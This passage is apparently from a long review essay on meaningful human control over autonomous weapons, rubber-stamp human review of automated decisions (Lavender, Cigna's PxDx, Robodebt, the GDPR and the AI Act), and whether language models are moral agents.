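Their account falls between two earlier positions. The philosopher Peter Asaro held that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda, a military lawyer, thought NATO's existing procedures for choosing targets could provide enough control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with Roorda that people can exercise control earlier than Asaro required, but doubted that procedures alone would make commanders understand their weapons. They also thought the robots of 2018 could not track the reasons that matter on a battlefield,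 such as whether someone is a civilian.

### How much the two conditions leave open

A commander's "reasons" can mean what she wants or what she ought to want. She might use a weapon to gain an advantage even though she knows it cannot spare civilians. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that the weapon is then under meaningful human control, because it serves her reasons, however bad they are. This makes sense as an account of responsibility, since she is plainly guilty. But it means that a treaty requiring meaningful human control would need other rules to protect civilians.

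The account also doesn't specify how reliably a weapon must respond. One mistake in 10,000 may be tolerable for a weapon on a ship alone at sea but not for one beside a busy airport. Someone has to choose the acceptable error rate, much as users of Floridi's spam filter had to choose a tolerance.

Tracing may be too easy to satisfy, because it requires only that someone be "in the position to understand" the system. An officer who has a 900-page manual but no time to read it might qualify. But perhaps nobody would qualify if the weapon keeps learning.

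Some critics, including the Holy See, hold that a machine should never control whether a human being lives or dies, however well it works. Tracking and tracing do not address this objection, which is much stronger against a weapon that seeks out people than against a gun that shoots at missiles.

### The moral gambit

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard argued in 2022 that it is unfair to blame people for the unpredictable actions of an autonomous weapon, because those people neither intended nor foresaw them. But those who design, build or deploy the weapon can take what Taddeo and Blanchard call a moral gambit, in which they hope that nothing unforeseen goes wrong and agree in advance to take the blame if it does.

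They must accept this responsibility willingly and with full knowledge of the risk. A general cannot impose it on a lieutenant, and it does not come automatically with rank. Taddeo and Blanchard thought that blaming people only because of their office creates scapegoats. They also found that Floridi's faultless responsibility, which Taddeo had helped apply to AI, was of limited use here because it does not assign blame.

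They allowed the gambit only for non-lethal weapons. They argued that using it with lethal weapons would mean gambling with other people's lives. Civilians have a right not to be attacked. Soldiers may have accepted that an enemy can kill them deliberately under shared rules, but not that they may die because someone else's gamble failed.

Taddeo and Blanchard classify weapons by purpose, so one meant to destroy equipment counts as non-lethal. The ship's gun and the Patriots of 2003 would probably count as non-lethal too, despite the three deaths. Taddeo and Blanchard could reply that armed forces must first reduce the risk of accidental deaths as far as possible, which the US Army had not done. But artillery also sometimes kills people its crew did not mean to hit. A gun that can only reach 1.5 km out to sea may be more predictable than a howitzer aimed at a town, so classifying weapons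 as lethal or non-lethal does not separate the predictable ones from the unpredictable ones.

A careful officer does not become guilty by accepting blame in advance, just as an innocent person does not become guilty by confessing. Asking someone to accept blame is therefore more useful as a test before the weapon is used. If nobody who understands a weapon is willing to answer for everything it may do, that is a good reason not to use it. The test works only if people can refuse safely, and a soldier under orders often can't.

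### Twenty seconds for a target

Software can also help kill people by proposing targets for human officers to approve. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) mentions Lavender and The Gospel, two such systems that the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza, and warns against confusing them with autonomous weapons.

The main claims about Lavender come from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. He reported that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that about 10% of its identifications were wrong. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that it was a man, and approved dozens a day.

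The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, so outsiders cannot easily test their claims. The two accounts do not conflict on every point, since an officer can spend 20 seconds on an examination that the rules require to be independent.

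If the officers were right, the reviews were short because there were too many names for the number of officers checking them. The ship's officer has 25 seconds because a missile is coming, but a decision about a name on a list can usually wait. Checking 60 names takes 20 minutes at 20 seconds each. At half an hour each, it would take 30 hours, or a day's work for about four officers. The army could have assigned those officers or approved fewer targets.

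The check also tested for the wrong property. A man might be a lawful target because he is a fighter, but confirming that he is male is almost no evidence that he is one. With a 10% error rate, about six of the 60 names would be wrong, and the check would miss most of them.

Reports from the wars of 2025 and 2026 are less detailed. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) notes that public information does not always show how far people were involved in a particular attack. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports activists' claims that drones able to choose and strike targets alone have appeared in some conflicts, though not widely. Without records of how long officers spent reviewing targets and how often they rejected them, outsiders cannot tell real review from a formality.

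### Whether speed saves lives

The case for fast weapons is strongest in defence. In 2003 Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. A navy that required human approval for every shot might lose ships. Sparrow made a similar prediction about air forces in 2007.

Fast weapons might also make fewer mistakes. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots could sometimes behave better than soldiers because they need not protect themselves. The Tornado case gives this some support. Its crew died partly because waiting seemed dangerous to the people in the battery, and an unmanned battery could have waited. But someone would have had to program it to wait, and a commander unwilling to lose an expensive radar might not have programmed it that way. *The Moral Case for the Development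 of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) opposes a ban, though it does not claim that using such weapons is right all things considered.

The case against speed is that two fast systems may react to each other. Suppose two hostile navies each have a system that responds within ten seconds by firing one more missile than the other side just fired. After a false alarm, one side fires one missile. Within a minute, the two sides have fired 21 missiles in total. If the officers need three minutes to discover the false alarm, the total reaches 171 by then.

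Each navy could limit how many missiles its system may fire, as brokers limit the size of orders. But no authority can make two navies at war stop firing, the way the futures exchange could stop everyone's trading for five seconds in 2010. Groups of AI agents could also outpace military oversight, according to an essay in War on the Rocks written in light of the civilian AI incidents of 2026.

### The UN talks

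Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a new rule. In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on elements for a future instrument, but left open whether it would be binding. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, urged states to negotiate a protocol within a year.

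A conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without that commitment. Its members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 and to decide later whether to consider making it binding. Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and that the US, Russia and Israel opposed them. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) had described the US and Russia as likely opponents before the conference. Brazil's ambassador complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

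The month before, 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee, which does not need consensus. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross as regretting the result in Geneva. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. Under those rules, a navy could probably keep its close-in guns, because they fire at missiles in a small area and officers can learn how the guns will behave. An army could not send out a drone to find and kill fighters on the drone's own, even if the officer who launched it understood it well and accepted all the blame.

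## 2016 to 2026: automated decisions about people and the human who signs them

Insurers, banks and welfare offices can nearly always wait a day or a week before making a decision. But they may not have enough people to read the files, so their reviewers can have too little time for each case, like the Israeli officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name.

### The throughput condition

The time condition for a single decision has a counterpart for a stream of decisions. It is the same rule that a manager uses to staff a call centre:

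Human review works only if the reviewers have enough time each hour to properly review every case that arrives in that hour.

In symbols, *c* × *m* ≤ *A*. For the insurer in the first example, *c* is 150 and *m* is ten, which makes 1,500 minutes of work every hour. The 25 doctors it needed can do that much only if they spend every minute on files. If each of them spends 45 minutes of every hour on files, the insurer needs 34.

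A single doctor who reads each file properly finishes six an hour while another 144 pile up. If the insurer will not accept a backlog, it must either send out some refusals unread or cut the time spent on each. Her average of 24 seconds per claim is *A* divided by *c*, so she cannot raise it by being more conscientious.

An insurer could also meet the condition on paper by declaring that 24 seconds is enough. So someone else should set *m*, perhaps by timing careful reviewers whose decisions are rarely overturned on appeal.

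### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2023 ProPublica, a US non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum published an investigation into Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", in which a computer flagged claims that did not match Cigna's list of accepted tests and treatments for each illness. Former employees said that doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the files, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

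Suppose a proper review of such a claim takes five minutes, and a full-time doctor works 320 hours in two months.

| | At 1.2 seconds each | At five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| All 300,000 refusals | 100 hours | 25,000 hours |
| The 121,000 refusals of one doctor | 40 hours | About 10,100 hours |
| Full-time doctors needed for all the refusals | Less than a third of one | About 78 |

The doctor who signed 121,000 refusals could not have reviewed them properly. Even if she had done nothing else for two months, she would have had only 9.5 seconds for each.

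The system also changed which claims were worth refusing. Former executives said that a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process by hand, so Cigna had paid many small claims. The cost of human review had unintentionally protected patients. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Cigna would have lost money if a doctor had spent $200 worth of time on each file, so the saving depended on nobody reading them.

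Patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated that only 5% would. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed Cigna's refusal to pay for a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test had found the deficiency, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. If 10% of the 300,000 refusals were wrong, and patients with good claims appealed no more often than the others, even a perfect appeals process would correct 1,500 mistakes and leave 28,500.

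Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes a Cigna statement saying that PxDx speeds up payment for common, cheap tests and that similar reviews are standard in the industry. Patients had already received their treatment, and most paid nothing extra even after a refusal. Cigna (2025) also denied in court that PxDx is an "algorithm".

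The point about treatment is fair, since getting an unexpected bill is better than going without a test, but van Terheyden did get a bill. What people call PxDx matters less. Even if it is only a list, it is an automated decision system if doctors sign whatever it flags.

Several patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) allowed part of their case to continue. Their health plans said a medical director would decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it could interpret this wording to permit PxDx. According to Hilton, Judge Dale Drozd answered that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language.

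He also ruled that three of the patients could not sue over PxDx, because Cigna had given evidence that it had not used PxDx on their claims. Courthouse News reports that he dismissed the claims for the unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment.

At this stage a judge mainly asks whether the patients would have a case if their allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that Cigna did anything wrong. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows that both sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, including nearly 2.1 million pages from Cigna. The trial is set for 30 November 2027, more than five years after the refusals that ProPublica counted.

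### What speed does to the person judged

People subject to automated decisions need time too. *Decision Time* (Susser, 2022) examines how the speed of these decisions affects them and distinguishes four aspects of speed.

Duration is how long a judgment takes. A quick judgment may come before the facts that matter, because what people do also takes time. In one of Susser's examples, someone posts a message threatening to kill a friend, and later posts reveal that the friend had just lured him to a surprise party. A program that deletes the message within a second, however advanced, cannot take the party into account because nobody has mentioned it yet. Deleting messages that quickly may also cut off a real quarrel that would have ended in agreement.

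Timing concerns whether the judgment comes before or after the act. Societies have always prevented some wrongs, for instance by locking doors, but somebody decides about the lock well beforehand. A fast program can judge each act individually and still stop it. A bank's fraud program can halt a payment, and a filter can block a post before anyone else sees it. Susser worries that such prevention will become the default simply because it is possible. He cites the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who warned that near-perfect enforcement also locks in the mistakes in badly written rules and removes a check on government power. Someone whom a program stops in advance may also never get to explain herself at a hearing, as a person accused of breaking a rule can.

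Frequency is how often people are judged. More frequent checks make it easier to detect a broken rule, as when an ankle monitor reports its position every minute instead of every hour. But a judgment of whether someone is creditworthy or likely to drop out of university is supposed to be based on a long period as a whole. Susser argues that if a program reacts to every new piece of data, the assessment turns into "endless tripwires". People then have less time to notice they are going wrong and make up for it.

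Calculating a person's score more often does not necessarily harm her. Suppose a credit score is the percentage of her last 60 monthly bills that she paid on time. One missed payment lowers it from 100 to 98.3, whether the agency calculates it once a month or once a second. She is harmed only if a lender withdraws her credit as soon as the score drops. A compulsory delay before the lender acts might therefore help her more than a rule against frequent scoring.

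Susser's fourth aspect, lived time, is how people experience automated decisions, and he admits that his remarks about it are speculative. People need time to understand a decision before they can learn from it or dispute it. If decisions come too quickly and too often, people may feel unable to challenge them and stop regarding them as legitimate. The time condition also applies to the person judged, who has to notice, understand, decide and act before it is too late. Someone with six months to appeal against one refusal has enough time, but someone whose score changes every day may face a new decision before she has finished disputing the last one.

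Speed can also shift costs to later stages of a process, where savings at the start may reappear as appeals. Susser calls this displacement. At Cigna, much of the cost would fall on patients who paid their bills without appealing. Speed can change the balance between values too. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, the contract's performance measures covered how fast the call centres responded but not whether their decisions were accurate. Some people also get more time than others. Facebook gave celebrities and politicians a slower review by better-trained staff before it removed their posts. Some lenders install devices that can disable a car as soon as a payment is late, mostly for borrowers with poor credit, while better-off borrowers get time to pay.

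Susser does not think speed is bad in itself. Defendants in the US have a right to a speedy trial, so a tool that helps lawyers search documents faster may be welcome, though one that hurried legislators might not be. A patient waiting for an insurer to approve an operation would presumably like an immediate yes. This suggests letting programs approve claims at any speed but requiring a person to read the file before refusing one.

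### European law on automated decisions

European law has moved some way towards such a rule. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The right covers decisions that have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, such as a refusal of credit. It does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still give their view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

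The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a human signature. The data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines finalised in 2018. They said that a token gesture does not count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A European insurer would be very unlikely to meet this standard by having a doctor sign 50 refusals in ten seconds.

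A company might also argue that its program only produces a number and that somebody else decides. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had reached her score. SCHUFA outlined its method but treated the weights as a trade secret, and said that the bank made the decision. The bank would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score.

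In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused applicants with low scores. The judges reasoned that people would otherwise have no effective protection, because the credit agency held the relevant information but the bank made the formal decision. By this reasoning, a program that marks medical claims for refusal may be making the decision even if a doctor signs the letter.

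The court did not define "strongly". The rule plainly applies to a bank that refuses 99 of every 100 applicants with low scores, but lawyers will disagree about one that refuses 70. The percentage is also an imperfect guide, since a careful reviewer may agree with an accurate score nearly every time. The time she spends and the evidence she looks at would be better signs of how much she relies on the score.

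In February 2025 the same court ruled on an Austrian case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. It held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The ruling makes companies more answerable for such decisions, though someone still needs time to give the explanation.

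Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

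These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the Act's listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring, hiring and public benefits. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the start to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as lifts, that already have their own EU safety rules.

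Even then, Article 14 might not cover a system like PxDx. The Act's list includes pricing and risk assessment in health insurance but does not mention private insurers refusing claims. Its definition of AI also excludes programs that only follow rules written entirely by people, and a program that applies a list of approved tests may be one of these. Article 22 does not have this gap, because it applies to any kind of automated processing. Neither article sets a maximum caseload, so an employer could train its reviewers, give them a stop button and full authority, and still assign each 1,200 files a day.

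### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such rules can do harm. He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials keep their discretion, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful". His argument has two steps:

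1. People cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. Experiments on automation bias, among other evidence, suggest that they often follow bad advice from a program and override good advice.
2. The policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. A government can adopt a controversial program because a human being will check it, and can blame that human being when it fails.

*Algorithms and Autonomy* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) describes the case of Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether defendants will offend again. It rated Loomis as high risk on all three of its scales, but the company behind it would not disclose how it weighed the factors. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges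 to use the scores if they received written warnings about the program's limits and did not let a score determine the sentence. The court thus accepted a secret method because the judge had discretion, although no one could tell how far the scores had influenced him.

Green wanted to move the burden from human reviewers to institutions, but he did not conclude that governments should remove the reviewers. Under his proposal, an agency would have to justify using a program at all, and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it. The public could then review that justification and approve or reject it.

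This has an advantage under the throughput condition, because the agency has to justify a program only once, however many cases it later decides. Fifty people could spend a month on a program that will handle 300,000 claims. But they would not find the patient whose case is unusual, so somebody would still need to hear appeals.

One reply to Green is that some reviewers do better than he suggests. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child welfare hotline use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were more likely to go against the score when it was wrong, though they did not know about the fault. They could do this because they also had other information about the family. Green could accept this result as the kind of evidence he wants agencies to produce,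 and it does not support systems whose reviewers never open the file.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, are more hopeful about oversight. They use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility disappears because people wrongly treat a machine as a moral agent. In their view, organisations create ethics sinks through the design of their systems and procedures, and can avoid them. Schmitz and Bryson recommend that organisations keep clear lines of human accountability, make sure staff can verify that a system works, and introduce AI only where it does not damage the organisation's legitimacy or its long-term care for the public.

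Schmitz and Bryson point out that a reviewer can check a program's output without understanding its inner workings. If the program marks the points on which two documents disagree, she can read the documents and see whether it is right. This is a good answer to the worry that AI is too opaque to check. But reading the documents takes time, and if the office bought the program to avoid reading them, checking it this way removes most of the saving. Whether an institution meets their conditions, or Green's, depends on what it is willing to pay for.

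The Cigna case suggests another reply to Green's fear that a rule requiring human review may give false reassurance. Such a rule also gives people something to enforce when the review is a sham. Cigna's patients could sue partly because their plans promised that a medical director would decide. If the plans had let a computer decide, Cigna could have admitted everything in ProPublica's report without breaching them. The weakness of this reply is that courts work much more slowly than the systems they judge.

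### Robodebt

The Australian government removed most of the human checking from its search for welfare overpayments, and senior officials later had to explain themselves in public. The scheme, later known as Robodebt, ran from 2015 to 2019 and compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their tax records.

Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often showed only a yearly total, which the program divided evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job, claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. The program averages her annual income of A$13,000 to A$500 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$150, it calculates that she was overpaid A$175 for each fortnight on benefits, or A$2,275 in all,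 although she owes nothing.

Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 such mismatches a year, and often asked employers for payslips. By late 2016 the agency was sending out about 20,000 letters a week. Recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from years before. The federal judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

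Nobody at the agency controlled or knew about each debt, so premise 3 of the argument about fast machines was true of most of the debts. But the mistake was in the method, and anyone could find it by reading a short description. Lawyers in one department had done so in 2014, and advised that averaging income this way would be unlawful without a change in legislation. The scheme went ahead anyway. At least one compliance officer who knew the old procedure later wrote to the head of her department to object.

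A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel witnesses, questioned ministers and department heads and reported in July 2023. Commissioner Catherine Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison denied this. In 2024 the public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. They included two former department heads, who could not be disciplined because they had left. In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

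Robodebt is strong evidence against the view that automation on this scale leaves nobody responsible. Some of the people who designed and defended the scheme knew about its legal problem and had years in which they could have stopped it. But it took a court case, a class action and a public inquiry to make them answer for it, and few people who receive one wrong bill can bring that about.

### A decider who grasps what is at stake

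Suppose a government used a program that got every debt right. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that when the stakes are high, people would still be missing something. Her examples include a sentence of life imprisonment and an insurer's refusal to pay for life-saving treatment. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People owe one another recognition respect, the respect that is due to someone simply as a person.
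2. When a judge, doctor or similar official makes a decision that can change someone's life, this respect requires a decider who understands what it means for that person and takes responsibility for it.
3. An AI system cannot do this.
4. So leaving the decision to an AI system fails to respect the person, even if the decision is correct.

Susienka draws on Sparrow and on Purves and colleagues, but she is more concerned with what the person in front of the judge is owed than with whether a machine can judge well. She answers the objection that a machine would at least treat everyone the same by arguing that people can all be treated alike without anyone being recognised. Even if AI could one day bear the moral weight, she doubts that people should hand it over, because the machine would not be in the relationship that creates the duty.

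She thinks deciders also lose the chance to question the rules they apply. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence on one person after another may begin to ask whether the law is right. The officer who objected to Robodebt had seen how the old checks worked, and a department that no longer needs such officers also loses their objections.

Susienka's case is weaker where she complains that a program judges people by statistics. She writes that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case", but doctors use survival rates to advise individual patients, and would be negligent if they ignored them. Paul's score of 34% was some evidence about him, but he could reasonably object that nobody asked why he had moved so often.

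The legal scholar Aziz Huq is sceptical of a general right to a human decision, though Susienka cites him as an advocate of one. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) he argued that people would do better with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, since human deciders can be biased and opaque too. If a human judge wrongly imprisons more people than a program would, some defendants will prefer the program. Susienka acknowledges this, especially where people have suffered from prejudiced officials, and she wants the public to decide which cases need a human being.

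Adding a person with the power to override the program would not satisfy her. She argues that such people seldom use that power and may become moral crumple zones. Cigna's patients formally had a human decider already, so a right to one is worth little unless it guarantees the decider enough time to learn what is at stake. Spending that time on every cheap blood test would be expensive, and many patients would rather have the money than the attention. It is more practical for refusals with grave consequences. If an insurer refused 300,000 claims in two months, and 3,000 of them concerned treatment for a life-threatening illness, ten full-time doctors could spend an hour on each of those 3,000 in that time.

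## 2023 to 2026: whether language models change the answer on moral agency

The program that refused Paul parole could not process a letter about his mother. A language model can read the letter, explain why his changes of address should not count against him, answer an official who disagrees, and change its recommendation if the official makes a good point. Earlier critics of machine agency mostly considered simpler programs, so some of their arguments should be reexamined.

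A language model is a neural network that developers first train on a huge collection of writing to predict the next word or part of a word. They then adjust it to produce more of the answers that human raters prefer. Philosophers disagree about whether a system trained this way can understand a moral reason, or even act.

### Floridi on action without intelligence

About three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Floridi (2023) wrote in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* that language models "do not think, reason or understand". He thought the new development was that people had separated the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent. He called this *agere sine intelligere*, which he later explained as acting without understanding.

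Floridi contrasted ChatGPT with a sea wave, which changes a beach but cannot learn to do it better. ChatGPT's answers had improved through reinforcement learning, though he thought this had happened without any understanding. He said that people had previously seen this kind of agency only in nature or the supernatural, as with animals, gods and ghosts.

In 2025 he defended what he called the multiple realisability of agency, the view that different kinds of thing can be agents, just as both gears and a quartz crystal can keep time. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) reports that he introduced the terms "Artificial Agency" and "Artificial Social Agency" for the agency AI agents have, which he distinguished from biological purpose, mechanical determinism and human intention. On this view, we can establish that something is an agent before we know what kind of agent it is.

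Part of Floridi's evidence in 2023 was that ChatGPT made silly mistakes, such as failing to name Laura's mother's only daughter. He noted even then that such errors were disappearing. In Adnkronos' *Floridi sull'AI*, an interview from October 2026, he expects the next systems to be better still but says they will lack understanding. His claim therefore no longer depends on mistakes, which makes it hard to say what a model would have to do to prove him wrong. Striano, in *Can artificial agents act?*, suggests that the answer probably depends on how we define intelligence. Language models plainly have some if it means solving problems, but Floridi may be right if it means grasping what a problem is about. He still needs a test for grasping that is not itself another problem to solve.

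### What he kept from 2004

Floridi's emphasis has changed a good deal, but he has never withdrawn the theory he published with Sanders. He cites it in the 2023 paper as the source of the term "artificial agency", and cites the two papers together in a reply published in Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*.

| Question | 2004 | 2023 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What makes something an agent? | It responds, acts unprompted and changes its own rules | It acts successfully and can learn to do better |
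| Does an agent need a mind? | No | No |
| Does the machine have one? | Left open, since observers cannot look inside | No, it understands nothing |
| Does the answer depend on the level of abstraction? | Yes, for agency | The 2023 paper does not mention levels |
| Is it a moral agent? | Yes, if its actions can cause good or evil | The 2023 paper does not say |
| Can it be responsible? | No | No, and people cannot pass their responsibility to it |

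The third row conflicts with an argument he used earlier. He had said that viewers who could not tell a human carer from a machine on camera should treat both as moral agents. He now warns against inferring understanding from performance. In TPI's *Qual è la morale dell'Intelligenza artificiale*, he says that a dishwasher washes dishes better than he does but doesn't know how to wash. The two positions can be reconciled if the footage was evidence only of agency, not of understanding. But then he needs other evidence that the machine understands nothing, such as facts about how developers build it.

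Floridi's silence on moral agency matters more. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, the announcement of a lecture by Floridi, describes AI systems as acting effectively and with significant consequences, but without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning. Such systems would be moral agents under the 2004 definition but not under the standard one. Johnson argued that computers are not moral agents because they lack intention, and Floridi now agrees that they lack it. In Scienza in rete's *L’intelligenza artificiale come progetto umano. Intervista a Luciano Floridi*, he also calls AI an "active tool", and few people would call a tool a moral agent.

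He has been much clearer about responsibility. He told TPI that people can delegate calculation but not responsibility. He added that as the chain of people behind a decision gets longer, everyone becomes a little responsible and nobody responsible enough. So neither the earlier theory nor the later one supports filling a responsibility gap by holding the machine responsible.

### Models that act only with people

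Carrigan (2023), in *The unintelligent agency of generative AI*, objected to the claim that agency had been "liberated" from intelligence, because ChatGPT is not a free-standing system. Floridi's own paper contains some of the evidence: contractors in Kenya labelled harmful content for ChatGPT's training for less than $2 an hour, and ChatGPT can be connected to another program, Wolfram Alpha, which does the mathematics. If a model refuses to write a threat, that is partly because people in Nairobi labelled threats as harmful.

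Floridi also attributes the success of AI to what he calls enveloping, or adapting the surroundings to suit the machine. A dishwasher works because somebody built a box around it, and a model can process insurance claims because somebody standardised the forms. It seems odd to credit the machine alone when its success depended on people adapting its surroundings.

However, people also depend on others when they act. A surgeon needs nurses, instruments and a power supply, and she learned her trade from other surgeons, but she still performs the operation. A model's dependence on people therefore does not rule out that the model acts, though it does show that an investigation should look beyond the model.

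Timaite and Castelle (2025) go further in *Agents Without Agency*. They argue that agency arises from social interactions rather than being a property inside an individual, and that it can vary with the observer and the legal context. They warn that companies may have an incentive to persuade the public that models are agents, because this shifts blame from the company to an opaque network. That is a good reason to distrust the word "agent" in advertisements. But a company could just as conveniently call its model a mere tool when a customer complains that the model broke a promise, so we cannot tell from the incentive which description is right.

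Sometimes it is hard to separate the person's contribution from the model's. *Transforming Agency* (2024) distinguishes assisted and extended agency from a closer mixture that it calls "midtended" agency. One example may be a writer who accepts a suggested ending to her sentence before she has decided what she wants to say. If the parole officer reads a model's fluent recommendation before forming his own view, some of his reasons may come from the model, and he may not be able to say which ones.

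### Recognising and acting on reasons

The case for moral agency has become stronger since 2021 because language models can do something that resembles moral discussion. It draws on the theory of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which also underlies the account of meaningful human control over weapons. Fischer and Ravizza divided responsiveness to reasons into receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the ability to act on them.

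Receptivity has to follow an understandable pattern. An official who would release a man for nursing his mother, but not for nursing both his parents, has not understood why nursing counts. Some of the reasons a person recognises must also be moral ones. Fischer and Ravizza set a weaker requirement for reactivity, because people often see what they should do and fail to do it. The same process need only lead the person to act on a good reason in some possible situation.

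The argument for language models then runs as follows:

1. A being that regularly recognises moral reasons, and can act on them, has the main ability that moral agency requires.
2. Some language models give moral reasons, respond to objections and revise their conclusions, including in cases that nobody prepared them for.
3. So those models have the main ability that moral agency requires.

List, who thought a machine could in principle be responsible, said that the systems of 2021 could not judge whether their own decisions were fair. A language model can at least produce such a judgment when asked. But the second premise requires more, because a model could give the right reasons without those reasons affecting its conclusions.

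Even if both premises are true, they are not enough for Fischer and Ravizza, who also required that the process be the person's own. For them, this depends partly on the history of the process. The person must have come to see herself as the source of her actions and as a fair target for other people's reactions to them. A developer can quickly train a model to write "I take responsibility", but this would not be what Fischer and Ravizza had in mind.

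### Agency by degrees

*Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no question with five dimensions, and a system can score high or low on each. The table below applies them to a chatbot that only answers questions and to an AI agent that can use a computer. The first three chatbot entries follow Dung's examples.

| Dimension | What it measures | Chatbot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
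| Goal-directedness | Whether it keeps seeking certain states when circumstances change | Some, since predicting text well counts as a goal | More, since it tries another route when one fails |
| Autonomy | Whether it starts by itself and relies on what it has learned | Low, since it waits for a prompt | Higher, since one instruction can start hours of work |
| Efficacy | Whether it changes the world without someone else's help | None, since it only gives text to a person | Some, since it can send messages and change files |
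| Planning | How far ahead it can organise its steps | Little | Many steps |
| Intentionality | Whether it acts for reasons | Disputed | Disputed |

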